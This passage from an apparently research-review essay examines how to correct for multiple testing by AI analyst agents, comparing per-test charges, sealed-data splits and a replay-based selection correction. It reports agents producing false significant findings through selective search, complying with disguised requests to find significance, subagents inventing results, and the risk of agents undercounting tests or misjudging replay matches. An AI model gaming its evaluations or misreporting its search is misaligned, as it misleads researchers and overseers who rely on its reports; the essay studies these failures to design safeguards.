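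### Why free looks need some limit

The case for charging every test is that an agent that can test for free has no reason to be selective. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* reports that experimenters asked an agent at Meta to find any seven-day period with a significant result. A four-week experiment contains 22 overlapping seven-day periods.

Agents also overuse tools even when they have nothing to gain from selective reporting. *LightSearcher* (2025) describes how models trained to answer questions with a search tool keep searching to make sure they are right, because their reward depends mostly on accuracy. Its method penalises searches beyond the smallest number that has already produced a good answer.

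In the split design, a long search could fill the short list of confirmatory tests with false leads. Charging every test would give the agent a reason to consider which hypotheses are worth testing.

### How large the charge should be

Economists have studied a similar question about drug trials. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2021), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, imagine a regulator who sets the significance threshold and a company that decides whether to run a trial. The company pays the research cost C and earns a benefit b for each of J treatments that the trial finds effective. If none of the treatments works and each test has a false positive rate of α, the company still expects to earn b × J × α from false positives. The regulator wants to make such a trial unprofitable without discouraging useful ones, so it chooses the threshold at which this income equals the cost:

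α = C / (b × J)

Suppose a trial costs 5 and each approval is worth 100. With one treatment, the threshold is 0.05. If the company can test ten treatments for the same total cost of 5, the threshold falls to 0.005, which is the Bonferroni correction. If each treatment costs 5 instead, the total is 50 and the threshold stays at 0.05. No correction is necessary because the company already pays for every additional chance of a false positive.

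The model extends 2016 work by the economist Aleksey Tetenov, who studied a single test. Real research costs fall between the two extremes. Using published data on clinical trials, Viviano and colleagues calculate that if 5% is the right threshold for one test, it should be 3.2% for two tests and 2.6% for three, approaching 1.4% as the number grows. The Bonferroni correction would set 2.5% and 1.7%, approaching zero. For field experiments in economics, where additional treatments raise the cost only slightly, the thresholds they calculate are closer to Bonferroni's.

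For an AI analyst, nearly all of the cost is fixed. Someone has already paid for the data, and running another specification costs less than two cents at the prices Miao and colleagues reported. This reasoning therefore supports a nearly full correction for multiple testing.

With a flat penalty per test, the total deduction grows with the number of tests. Suppose an agent earns one point for every significant finding at a threshold of 0.05. A test of pure noise then earns 0.05 points on average. If the penalty is 0.01, the agent still gains an average of 0.04 points from each such test and should run as many as it can. The penalty has to be at least 0.05 to remove that gain. But if the harness also deducts 0.05 for each plot and check, four looks lose the agent 0.20 points, more than the diagnostic in the example is worth. A flat penalty on every look therefore can't remove the gain from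 testing noise without also discouraging diagnostics like this one.

Viviano and colleagues assume that the researcher specifies the tests in advance and does not report selectively. They also study separate treatments or groups of patients, each with its own decision, while an AI analyst often tries many specifications for one hypothesis. If the researcher needs only one success to be rewarded, their model implies limiting the chance of any false positive, a rule better suited to an agent with a single headline result. Their argument also assumes that the researcher responds to incentives, and it is not clear that AI agents do this well.

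### What agents do when tests cost something

No published experiment appears to have run the same analysis agents under both designs and compared how much they explored. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) comes closest. A language model proposed trading strategies, tested them on past share prices and revised them, up to 100 times per search. In some searches, a strategy had to beat a bar set at the estimated best score that luck alone would produce, given the number of strategies tried so far and the spread of their scores.

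The bar hardly changed how widely the models searched. GPT-4.1 tried a median of 26 distinct hypotheses with it and 25 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried a median of 44 in both cases. But the bar did change what the models reported. With it, 36 of 37 searches ended without a certified discovery, while without it the models reported a strategy in all 16 searches.

This is only weak evidence that a charge does not discourage exploration, because the budget was the same in both conditions and the model in this comparison saw its raw scores but not the bar. In a separate set of runs, with only three per condition, GPT-4.1 tried a median of 24 distinct hypotheses when it could see the bar and 26 when it could not.

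Gençay also tried having the harness stop the search once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The searches then ended after 8 or 9 trials, with about six distinct hypotheses, and cost roughly $0.10 instead of $1.80. The full searches did not find convincing strategies either, so stopping early seems to have lost little. But the data contained no planted strategy known to work, so the experiment cannot show how many real discoveries the rule would miss.

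Instructions about significance can also make agents more cautious. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents searched for ways to forecast returns and claimed success in 16% to 44% of samples that contained no effect. A regression test with a Holm correction gave false positives in 8%. Naming a significance level in the prompt reduced the agents' false positives, but they also detected fewer real effects. The agents may have only applied a stricter standard of evidence, without changing how much they explored.

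### Lessons from penalties on tool calls

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes, provides more evidence, although the tasks are different. Developers often deduct a little reward for each tool call, which is similar to a flat penalty on each test.

In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on tasks in 22 languages and let it call a translation tool up to twice per task. They compared training with no penalty for calls, with a flat penalty of 0.1 per call, and with a gated penalty that applied only when the model had usually solved the same task without the tool. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions, with tool use as a percentage of the two calls allowed.

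| Training | Score, low-resource languages | Tool use | Score, high-resource languages | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.3 | 1.4% | 82.3 | 0.0% |
| No penalty | 76.0 | 66.2% | 82.3 | 77.2% |
| Flat penalty | 48.7 | 1.4% | 82.0 | 0.3% |
| Gated penalty | 74.5 | 47.5% | 80.7 | 19.7% |

When calls carried no penalty, the model used the tool heavily in high-resource languages such as French and Chinese without improving its score. The flat penalty eliminated both these wasted calls and the useful ones. In low-resource languages such as Hausa and Zulu, the model stopped translating and lost the whole 27-point gain.

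The penalty was too small to justify this. Two calls lost the model 0.2 points, while translation raised the average score on those questions by about 0.27. A model that maximized its score after penalties would have kept translating. Jayarao and colleagues tried other penalty strengths and got the same low level of tool use. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) suggests a likely reason: a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help. An AI analyst trained with a flat penalty could likewise give up diagnostics whose benefits exceed the penalty.

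Tool use can also fall without a penalty. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that models trained on visual tasks almost stopped using their tools under ordinary reinforcement learning, while their accuracy improved. But models trained without the tools ended up less accurate, so the early calls seem to have helped the tool-using models learn. In the translation study, the model trained without a penalty kept using its tool, so the penalty probably caused the collapse in tool use there.

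This evidence is indirect because translating a question makes a correct answer more likely without affecting the standard of evidence, whereas another look at a data set can lead the agent to either the right model or a false positive.

### How agents divide a limited budget

Agents can also allocate tests badly when there is no charge for them. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five language models a simulated laboratory campaign with 60 noisy measurements. The models could use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and had to nominate the best candidate at the end. There was no charge per test, but every re-test left one fewer measurement for new candidates.

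On an artificial data set, two simple scripted strategies used 24% and 38% of their measurements for re-tests. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75% and 94%, and GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often nominated a candidate it had measured once. Each of the five models nominated worse candidates on average than either script did.

The three models that re-tested most had run out of new candidates worth trying. On data from a real protein, DeepSeek V3.1 spread its 60 measurements over an average of only 2.4 different candidates. Giving these models a list of ten untried candidates cut their re-testing sharply, while giving them a summary of their own results changed it by at most five percentage points. A charge for re-tests might also have reduced them, but it wouldn't have supplied new candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro already checked too little on the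 artificial data, so a charge on every measurement would probably have made things worse.

Some researchers have had to force agents to explore. In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often committed to an approach too early, so the researchers barred them from starting the paper during the first 48 hours unless another agent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still settled on unpromising approaches too quickly.

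### Exempting diagnostics

One compromise is to charge for hypothesis tests but exempt diagnostics, which can be valuable. When asked about a strange metric, Meta's agent found in ten minutes that the system counted it twice on days when experiment versions rotated. The investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. Of the agent's 97 procedures, 52 mainly check whether a result can be trusted.

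However, an agent can relabel a hypothesis test as a diagnostic. Suppose it runs 20 independent regressions on noise, calls one the main analysis and the other 19 robustness checks, and reports whichever is significant. If the harness charges for only one test, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%, the same as with no correction.

One Meta experimenter noticed that a result would become significant without a certain date, and asked the AI agent for "any valid reasons we can justify removing this date". The purpose of the request is to get a significant result, although it sounds like a check on data quality. Meta's audit of completed sessions addresses this by checking what the launch decision is based on. Analysts may examine anything while debugging, but the decision should use the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began.

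The harness can enforce a similar rule without judging the agent's intentions. In a randomised experiment, it can run checks for outliers and missing values with the treatment column hidden, as Fafchamps and Labonne suggest for data cleaning. It can also freeze the main analysis before it allows any free checks, so that they can't change which result the agent reports, and then publish the checks alongside the main result.

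If the analysis is frozen, the agent can't change the model when a check shows that it is wrong. One solution is to let the agent name a fallback model in advance and test each of the two models at the 0.025 level. For an effect with an expected z-score of 4, this lowers the power from 0.979 to 0.961. The agent can then switch to the fallback for any reason, and the chance of a false positive remains at most 5%.

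Another option is to charge only for tests beyond a set allowance. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trains agents on tasks with a known number of necessary tool calls and penalises only calls beyond one and a half times that number, so a four-call task allows six without penalty. This leaves room for exploration, but nobody knows how many tests a new data set needs. The allowance also belongs only in the training reward, not in the correction for multiple testing. If the correction ignored an agent's first ten tests, ten independent tests of noise would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time.

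Developers could also charge different amounts for different kinds of test. *ToolSciVer* (2026) penalises malformed calls, failed calls and repeated errors during training, all of which software can identify without guessing why the agent made the call. Useful checks are harder to charge for. In Karim and Keon's simulations, the best scripted strategy re-tested about once per round on the artificial data and hardly ever on the protein data, so no single charge would suit both.

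Rewarding agents for running checks can also encourage unhelpful ones. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used an image tool, and both helpful and harmful tool calls increased. Similarly, an agent rewarded for robustness checks could run many easy ones that its result is certain to pass.

A correction for the number of tests can still reward useless ones. In Gençay's system, adding a strategy with an average score reduces the spread of scores, which lowers the bar a strategy must clear. After 100 trials, one such strategy shrinks the spread by about 0.5%, while the larger number of trials raises the bar by only about 0.1%. In replays of recorded searches, adding 30 near-average strategies lowered the bar's Sharpe ratio (a strategy's average return divided by its volatility) by a median of 0.18. Gençay prevents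 this by never lowering the bar.

The gated penalty from the translation study may be the most promising way to train an analyst to avoid waste. A developer could create data sets with known effects, run the analyst on each one several times, and penalise looks only on those where it usually finds the right answer without them. This requires known answers, so it works for training but not for a new research question.

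On exploration data, the harness doesn't have to distinguish diagnostics from hypothesis tests, because neither affects the final threshold. Developers can still add a small penalty for computing time during exploration to limit waste. If the penalty is too large, the agent will explore too little and may miss real effects.

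## Does charging every test lead an agent to hide its search?

An agent charged for every test can run fewer tests or leave some out of the count. How easily it can leave tests out depends on who keeps the count and what qualifies as a test.

### Who counts the tests

Suppose an agent that reports its own tests has run 20, and the smallest p-value is 0.004. The Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests is 0.0025, so the result fails. If the agent reports only 12 of the tests, including that one, the threshold rises to 0.0042 and the result passes. An agent that always leaves out the eight weakest results from 20 independent tests on pure noise raises the family-wise error rate from just under 5% to 8%. Reporting only the best test raises it to 64%.

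Other kinds of charge also reward an agent for leaving out tests. With a flat penalty of 0.01 points per test, leaving out eight tests raises its score by 0.08 points. With LORD, an agent that leaves out 99 tests that found nothing can use the threshold for a first test, which is about 130 times more lenient than the threshold for the hundredth.

An agent could misreport its search without intending to mislead anyone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents that worked on a project for days acknowledged explicit rules early on and later ignored them. An agent that has to remember how many regressions it ran over several days could easily get the number wrong.

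If the harness logs every execution and the agent can't delete entries, a charge rewards searching outside the log, for example in another session or on a second copy of the data. It also rewards packing more tests into each execution, since one script can run 100 regressions. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes a design that makes tests easier to count and check. Meta's agent used to write its own Python code for most requests, but now it mainly uses command-line tools that accept only fixed arguments. When the agent writes a structured report, the software rejects any table or figure it can't trace to the output of one of these tools. This prevents invented numbers, but the agent can still choose which real ones to include.

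Even with a complete log, someone must decide which logged steps to charge for. If tables are free and tests are not, an agent can search through a table and incur a charge only for testing its most striking entry, as in the earlier example of the four restaurant chains. The agent hasn't hidden its search, because anyone who reads the log can see the table, but the charge has given it a reason to search with tables instead of tests.

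### What models of private research predict

Economists have studied a similar problem with human researchers, who can search in private and choose which results to reveal. Some of their models are surprisingly optimistic about disclosure. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) considers a biased researcher whose results others can verify but whose effort they can't observe. In equilibrium, the researcher does more research than if others could observe the effort, and discloses all of it. The researcher does the extra work because a sceptical reader who expects ten results and sees seven will assume that the other three were bad. Henry concludes that forcing researchers to disclose everything can be harmful, because it reduces this extra research, which may benefit society. He finds mandatory disclosure more attractive in other cases, where the researcher does withhold evidence.

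Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, reach a similar result for a sender who also designs each experiment. The sender persuades the receiver less often with private experiments than with public ones, but the receiver gets better information.

Both results depend on the reader adjusting to the researcher's incentives. To do this for an AI analyst's report, the reader would need a good idea of how many tests to expect, which is difficult when the same agent's count varies widely from run to run. A fixed rule that accepts any p-value of 0.05 or less makes no such adjustment.

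Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic private experimentation*, ask how many favourable results a researcher must show to persuade someone who knows that unfavourable ones may be missing. If each result is precise enough, a large number of favourable ones can persuade that person. But if the researcher can show only a limited number and has too much at stake, persuasion is impossible, because the researcher would keep searching until the required results turned up.

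AI analysts come close to that second case. Finding one significant result at the 0.05 level in pure noise takes 20 independent tests on average, and 20 specifications cost about 34 cents at the prices Miao and colleagues reported. A single reported p-value just below 0.05 should therefore persuade hardly anyone if nobody observed the search.

### When a limit leads to faking

*Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (Felgenhauer, 2021) has the model closest to a charge on every test, and it is less reassuring. In the model, a researcher wants to publish a claim that may be false. Without preregistration, the researcher can run any number of private experiments and show only a positive one. With preregistration, they can run at most one. In both cases, they can also fake a positive result at a cost.

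In Felgenhauer's numerical example, the claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time. Running an experiment lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.15, and faking lowers it by 0.75. Publishing raises it by 1 if the claim is true and by 0.7 if it is false.

After one negative result, the chance that the claim is true falls to 20%. Faking a positive result would then be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.75 = 0.01. A second experiment is worth 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.12, so a researcher who may continue will run it. If that is negative too, the claim is so unlikely to be true that faking would have a negative payoff. The researcher gives up after four negative results without ever faking a positive one. But a researcher who may run only one experiment can only give up after a negative result and get nothing, or fake a positive result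 and gain 0.01.

The table shows the consequences, with an honest researcher limited to one experiment for comparison.

| Rule and behaviour | Claims published | Share of published claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited private experiments | 79% | 37% |
| One experiment, no faking | 50% | 20% |
| One experiment, faked if negative | 100% | 50% |

A charge can have the same effect as the limit. If it raises the cost of each experiment from 0.15 to 0.27, the second experiment is worth only 0.002, and the researcher fakes a result instead. Felgenhauer also proves that, in this model, any researcher who would end up faking without the limit would also do so with it.

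However, a small change in the cost of faking would change the example's result. If faking cost 0.77 instead of 0.75, the researcher would give up after a negative result, and the limit would lower the share of false claims from 37% to 20%. For an AI analyst, the difficulty of faking depends largely on the harness. An agent that types its own p-values into a report can fake one with almost no effort, while an agent whose tests run on separate software would have to break into that software. The model also assumes that the researcher weighs these costs and would rather publish true claims than false ones, and it isn't clear how well either assumption describes an AI agent.

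Schorfheide and Wolpin (2016), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, model the other remedy, withholding some of the data. A policymaker has data from a randomised trial and wants to predict the effect of treatments that the trial did not include. The policymaker relies on modellers, who can adjust their models to fit whatever data they see. Withholding data wastes information, so giving the modellers all of it would be best if they did not adjust their models in this way. But when they do, a good fit to data they have seen is a poor guide to which model to trust, and a holdout sample can lead to better decisions. The case for a holdout would therefore be much weaker if the policymaker had a complete record of the modellers' search and knew how to correct for it.

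### Four agents on data without effects

The strongest evidence on selective reporting by current agents comes from Gunsilius and colleagues. They also simulated a version of their job programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had nine outcomes, from employment to psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The agents chose the outcome, the follow-up, the sample and the details of the regression. The researchers instructed the agents to report one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and to discuss its exploratory nature.

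| Agent | Trials with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

A single test fixed in advance would have been significant in about 5% of the trials. The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's code on new data without effects, it gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

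Real data gave the same result. The researchers took three published economics experiments and either shuffled the treatment or added an imaginary one. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 94% to 100% of these data sets, depending on the study.

Most of the agents did not conceal their search. GPT-6.1-Sol and the two Claude models applied a multiplicity correction to nearly all of their significant findings, correcting for a median of 312 to 378 tests by their own count. GPT-6-Luna did so for 58%. But no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its headline. Depending on the agent, the opening of the written report gave the corrected value for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the result. A reader would often learn about the search from the full report, but usually not from its first paragraph.

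The agents disclosed this much when disclosure had no effect on their reward. The experiment doesn't show whether they would still volunteer a count of 300 tests if each one lowered their score.

### Why the agents' own corrections fail

Even an honest count of the tests doesn't give a valid correction. When GPT-6.1-Sol's analysis of the restaurant data was replayed on random subsets of the restaurants, between 25% and 36% of the runs chose an analysis that was not among its original 26 specifications.

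Gunsilius and colleagues describe the agent's list as "both too short to be valid and long enough to erase the finding." A valid correction would have to count all 129 different analyses that the replays produced, but a Bonferroni correction for only 38 tests already raises the finding's p-value from 0.027 to 1.

Even with a family of analyses fixed in advance, the guarantee holds only on average over the analyses the agent might report. Suppose an agent has two analyses, A and B, with independent p-values and no real effects. It reports B if B's p-value is at or below 0.05, and otherwise reports A. Bonferroni sets the threshold for both at 0.025. Across all reports, the false positive rate is 4.9%, which is within the 5% limit. But the agent reports B only when its p-value is at or below 0.05, so half of the reports about B pass at 0.025, a false positive rate of 50%. For reports about A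 the rate is 2.5%, which is lower than necessary.

The agents' corrections were also inconsistent. In 49 simulated trials with a moderate real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 trials and applied no correction in the other nine. With these corrections, 30 of the 49 findings remained significant. With a correction based on how the agent actually chose its analysis, those 30 and nine more remained significant. Those nine had p-values between 0.003 and 0.02, above the threshold of 0.05/18 (about 0.0028). Three other findings in the same range were significant only because the agent had not corrected them.

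### Measuring selection without a log

That better correction does not count tests at all. Instead, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent to find out how much its choice depends on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full data once and reports an analysis with p-value p.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs the agent's original code on each.
3. The subsamples go into two groups. In the favourable group, the original analysis has a p-value of p or less, and in the other group it has a larger one.
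4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the same prompt and no memory of the first run, analyses each subsample from scratch.
5. After each replay, the agent states its model and null hypothesis, then judges whether they match those of the original analysis.

Let a₁ be the share of replays in the favourable group that pick the original analysis, and a₀ the share in the other group. The corrected p-value is

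p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀)

The denominator estimates how often the agent picks this analysis overall, because without a real effect, a p-value of p or less occurs with probability p. The ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, called the selection multiplier, compares how often the agent picks the analysis when the result is favourable with how often it picks it overall. If the result doesn't affect the agent's choice, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

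In the two-analysis example above, the multiplier at 0.05 is 1 for A and 20 for B. For the agent from the beginning of the report, which chooses its first analysis with probability 1 − p, the multiplier is 2 − p. At 0.05 the multiplier is 1.95, which gives the false positive rate of 1.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. Lowering the rate to 5% would require a reported p-value of at most 0.0253.

The method's correction does not depend on how many tests the agent ran or whether it disclosed them. An agent that tries 300 specifications and mentions three gets the same correction as one that lists all 300, if both choose their final analyses in the same way.

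### An agent that tried to restrain its search

The method can also detect selection that an agent does not acknowledge. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries. The prompt, written as if from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asked how immigration relates to support for the welfare state and told the agent to lead with the most compelling finding.

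The agent decided at the start to limit itself to six questions about welfare. After its first regression, it described the remaining questions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the question about support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate". A 10-point increase in the immigrant share of the population was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale, with a p-value of 0.0123.

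The researchers replayed the agent 1,000 times, each time on 16 of the 46 countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 replays in the favourable group and 32 of 500 in the other, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. Overall, it would pick this analysis about 6.5% of the time. The multiplier is 0.158/0.065, or 2.42, and the corrected p-value is about 0.03.

The finding therefore remains significant after allowing for the limited number of replays. A Bonferroni correction for the six regressions would have raised the p-value to 0.074. The results influenced the agent, but less than if it had always picked the smallest p-value.

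Comparing the finding with what other agents report would have missed this selection. Miao and colleagues proposed the m-value for this kind of comparison. It measures how extreme a result is among the analyses that agents with different personas produce from the same data. Gunsilius and colleagues collected 811 analyses from 60 runs with supporters, opponents and neutral teams. The chosen result had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable. A result won't look extreme if all the agents favour significant results in the same way.

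The restaurant data gave more mixed results. GPT-6-Luna's multiplier was 1.72, which raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound on the adjusted p-value was 0.052, so the finding narrowly failed. Two stronger GPT models had multipliers of 1.79 and 1.98.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1. In its run on the full data, it wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It mentioned the famous study behind the data in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data set barely changed the multiplier. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, so good behaviour on one task doesn't reliably predict good behaviour on another.

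### Error rates and power after the correction

Gunsilius and colleagues first tested the method on a simple program whose selection rule they knew. The program picked the smallest of six independent p-values 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. Without a correction, it would give a false positive about 22% of the time. With 100 replays per group, the replay test lowered that rate to 4.2%, and its result matched that of the exact correction in 98% of cases.

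They then applied it to GPT-6-Luna. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | One test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trials, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% (nominal) |
| Real studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | 5% (nominal) |
| Simulated trials, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trials, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

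The corrected error rates are close to 5%, but they come from small samples. The 5.1% rate comes from five false positives in 99 trials, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. Among the real studies, the rate ranged from 0% to 8.8%.

The correction has to be severe because this agent selected so heavily. The median multiplier in the simulated trials was 19, so a typical finding needed a p-value below about 0.0026. This is about as strict as a Bonferroni correction for the 18 combinations of outcome and follow-up, but far more lenient than one for the 300 or more tests the other agents counted.

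Some of the lost power comes from the agent's poor choices. In 12 of the 99 trials with the smaller effect, it picked an outcome that the programme did not affect. When it picked an affected outcome, the replay test detected the effect 56% of the time.

A split design would do about as well here. By the usual normal approximation, a single test on a sealed half of the participants would detect the smaller effect about 51% of the time, or 63% with a one-sided test. That assumes the agent always identifies employment as the right outcome after exploring the other half. The replay method lets the agent see all the data, which should help it choose an outcome, and the researcher can apply the method after the analysis is finished.

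### What the replay method needs

The method depends on the agent truthfully describing its final analysis and correctly judging whether two analyses match. An agent could lower its multiplier by denying that a favourable replay matched the original. Nothing in the experiments rewarded agents for doing so, but training them on the corrected p-value would create that incentive. Having a different model compare the analyses reduces the risk, and Gunsilius and colleagues used GPT-6.1-Sol to check GPT-6-Luna's matches on the restaurant data. The checker still relies on the agent's description unless it also reads the code.

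The agent's choices also have to be repeatable. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna picked its original analysis again in only 10% of the favourable replays and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 findings, no replay picked the original analysis, in which case the method gives no estimate and treats the finding as not significant. A vague request such as "find me something interesting" makes this more likely, because the agent has more analyses to choose from.

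Replays use smaller samples than the original run, often a tenth of the size. The correction is therefore valid only if the agent's preference for favourable results is at least as strong on a small sample as on the full one. If the preference is weaker on small samples, running more replays does not help. The method also needs independent units to sample, such as people or whole countries, and does not yet cover time series.

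Replays are expensive too. The simulated trials used 640 replays per finding. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid for a different task, 640 replays would cost about $1,075, and the 3,000 replays on the restaurant data would cost about $5,000. Running the original code on each subsample costs almost nothing by comparison. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it.

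The correction covers only choices the agent makes. If a person reads the result, changes the prompt and starts again, replaying the last session misses that part of the search.

### Evidence from working systems

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes people and agents searching together. Experimenters sometimes asked the agent to find or justify significant results, so Meta now audits completed sessions for three practices: searching across metrics or periods for significance, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending an experiment whose results are already known. The audit is possible because the transcripts include the requests. If flagged sessions had consequences for experimenters, some would presumably search elsewhere. Meta does not report how many sessions the audit flagged or whether behaviour changed afterwards.

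Agents sometimes refuse an openly improper request but carry it out when it is disguised. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes an experiment in which Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents four published data sets that showed little or no effect. When asked directly for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct. When the prompt described the search for such results as a way to report uncertainty, they tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. An agent might log such a search in full and sincerely label it a robustness check.

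Balani and Panda themselves show that a report can mislead even when there was no search to hide. They gave a language model fixed summaries of results and varied only the instructions. When told to be brutally critical, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 97% of responses. When told to look hard for positive signs in a study too small to be conclusive, it wrongly presented the result as a credible finding of no effect in every response. A complete log of tests would not have revealed either error. Another AI model judged the responses, and the instructions were extreme, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

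Developers of AI scientists, systems that carry out research and write papers, can also select what they report. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that a developer can submit many generated papers to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The public record for one such system, AI Scientist-v2, shows that its developers submitted three papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. That result would look much more impressive if the other two submissions had gone unreported. A log of a single agent's session would not show how many papers the developers submitted or how many failed.

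The same study provides the best evidence against the idea that agents routinely hide their work. Its researchers gave agents several days and thousands of dollars to answer open research questions, then read the raw model calls and all the code. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with ambitious claims and abandoned them for negative results when the evidence was weak. Before the experiments, seven of the 11 collaborators who responded expected the agents to cherry-pick or search for significance, and four expected them to misreport whether an experiment had succeeded.

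In five cases, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five before the final draft, but it had explicit instructions to check its helpers' work. The study included only five runs, and the agents knew that reviewers would grade their papers. It also looked for deception, which is a narrower problem than selective emphasis. The agents in the simulated job trials would mostly have passed the same check, since their p-values were real and many of their reports mentioned the number of tests.

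### The missing experiment

None of this evidence tests whether charging agents for each test leads them to hide their search. In the job-programme simulations, tests carried no charge and the prompt encouraged the agents to find something. At Meta, the pressure came from users. The agents in the open-ended research study had a computing budget but no penalty for the number of hypotheses they tried.

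A direct test would randomly assign the same agents to three conditions: no charge, a charge based on their own count, and a charge based on the harness's log. The researchers would compare each agent's reported count with the log. If the gap grew only when the agents' own count determined the charge, that would be good evidence that they were omitting tests to reduce it. If agents made more uncharged plots and tables when the log determined the charge, that would suggest they were searching in ways that did not count as tests.

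There is reason to expect some hiding if developers use the charge in training. Research on language models has found that training against visible misconduct can sometimes produce misconduct that is harder to see. The risk is probably smaller if the charge appears only in the agent's prompt, because the agent has not been trained on it.

Until someone runs this experiment, the safest approach is not to let an agent's own count of its tests determine its reward or its threshold. Researchers can still ask the agent to describe its search, which helps readers without penalizing the agent.

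### Hidden failures in the split design

The split design removes the reason to hide exploration, since exploration is free. It does not remove the reason to hide failed confirmatory tests.

Suppose a researcher starts 30 agents on the same exploration data, and each sends one hypothesis to the sealed data. If all 30 hypotheses are false and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 0.05 level is 79%. The researcher can then publish the report of a successful agent, which may have no information about the other 29. The report would correctly state that the agent fixed one test in advance and ran it once on data it had never seen.

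Correcting for all 30 tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. For the effect with an expected z-score of 2.83 in the sealed half, power falls from 81% to 38%. Researchers who run many agents therefore have a strong incentive to present each agent's work as a separate project.

Felgenhauer's model also applies to the split design, perhaps more directly than to the charge-all design. An agent with one confirmatory test is in the same position as a researcher who may run only one experiment. If the test fails, the agent can't try again, and faking a success may be its only way to earn a reward. The split design needs separate software to run the sealed test and publish the result, because an agent that reports its own result could invent one.

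The split design has less to count because it needs only a list of the tests that anyone has run on the sealed data, each with a written hypothesis and a decision rule. The charge-all design needs a record of every look in every session, including plots and tables when it is unclear whether they count as tests. If one party holds the sealed data and runs every test on it, that party can keep the split design's list without relying on the agents or the researcher.

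That no longer works if each researcher makes a separate split of the same public data set. Thirty researchers could then each seal a different random half and run one test on it. Each would have a complete record of their own work, but nobody would know that there had been 30 tests.

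## What happens when the sealed data are tested more than once?

An agent that works on a problem for days rarely has all its hypotheses ready at once. If it is improving a classifier, it needs to know whether its first change helped before it builds on it. If it is studying a job programme, it may go back to the exploration data to look at earnings after a test on employment fails. It therefore needs several rounds of confirmation, with more exploration in between. The argument that a sealed test stays valid however long the agent searches covers only one round, because it assumes that the sealed data have not influenced the choice of hypotheses.

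Each result the agent gets back weakens that assumption. Suppose an agent tests ten noise features on the same sealed data, one at a time, and the harness returns each feature's correlation with the outcome. If the agent then flips signs and adds up the features, as in the earlier noise example, the sum will pass a Bonferroni-corrected test on the sealed data nearly three times in ten. The agent never opened the sealed file, but the ten correlations gave it enough information about the rows to make them exploration data.

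### A separate portion for each hypothesis

The simplest remedy is never to test the same sealed rows twice. Sargsyan's software, which sets its thresholds with LORD, works this way:

1. Before any testing, the researcher sets aside the exploration data and divides the rest into separate portions, one for each hypothesis.
2. The agent writes code that tries to improve a model. The code receives only the exploration data.
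3. A fixed harness, which the agent did not write, takes the finished model and opens the portion reserved for that hypothesis. It measures the errors of the new model and of a baseline on every example.
4. The harness runs a permutation test. If the new model is no better than the baseline, the difference on each example is equally likely to favour either one. The harness flips the signs of these differences at random many times, and the p-value is the share of flips that give at least as large an average improvement as the real data.
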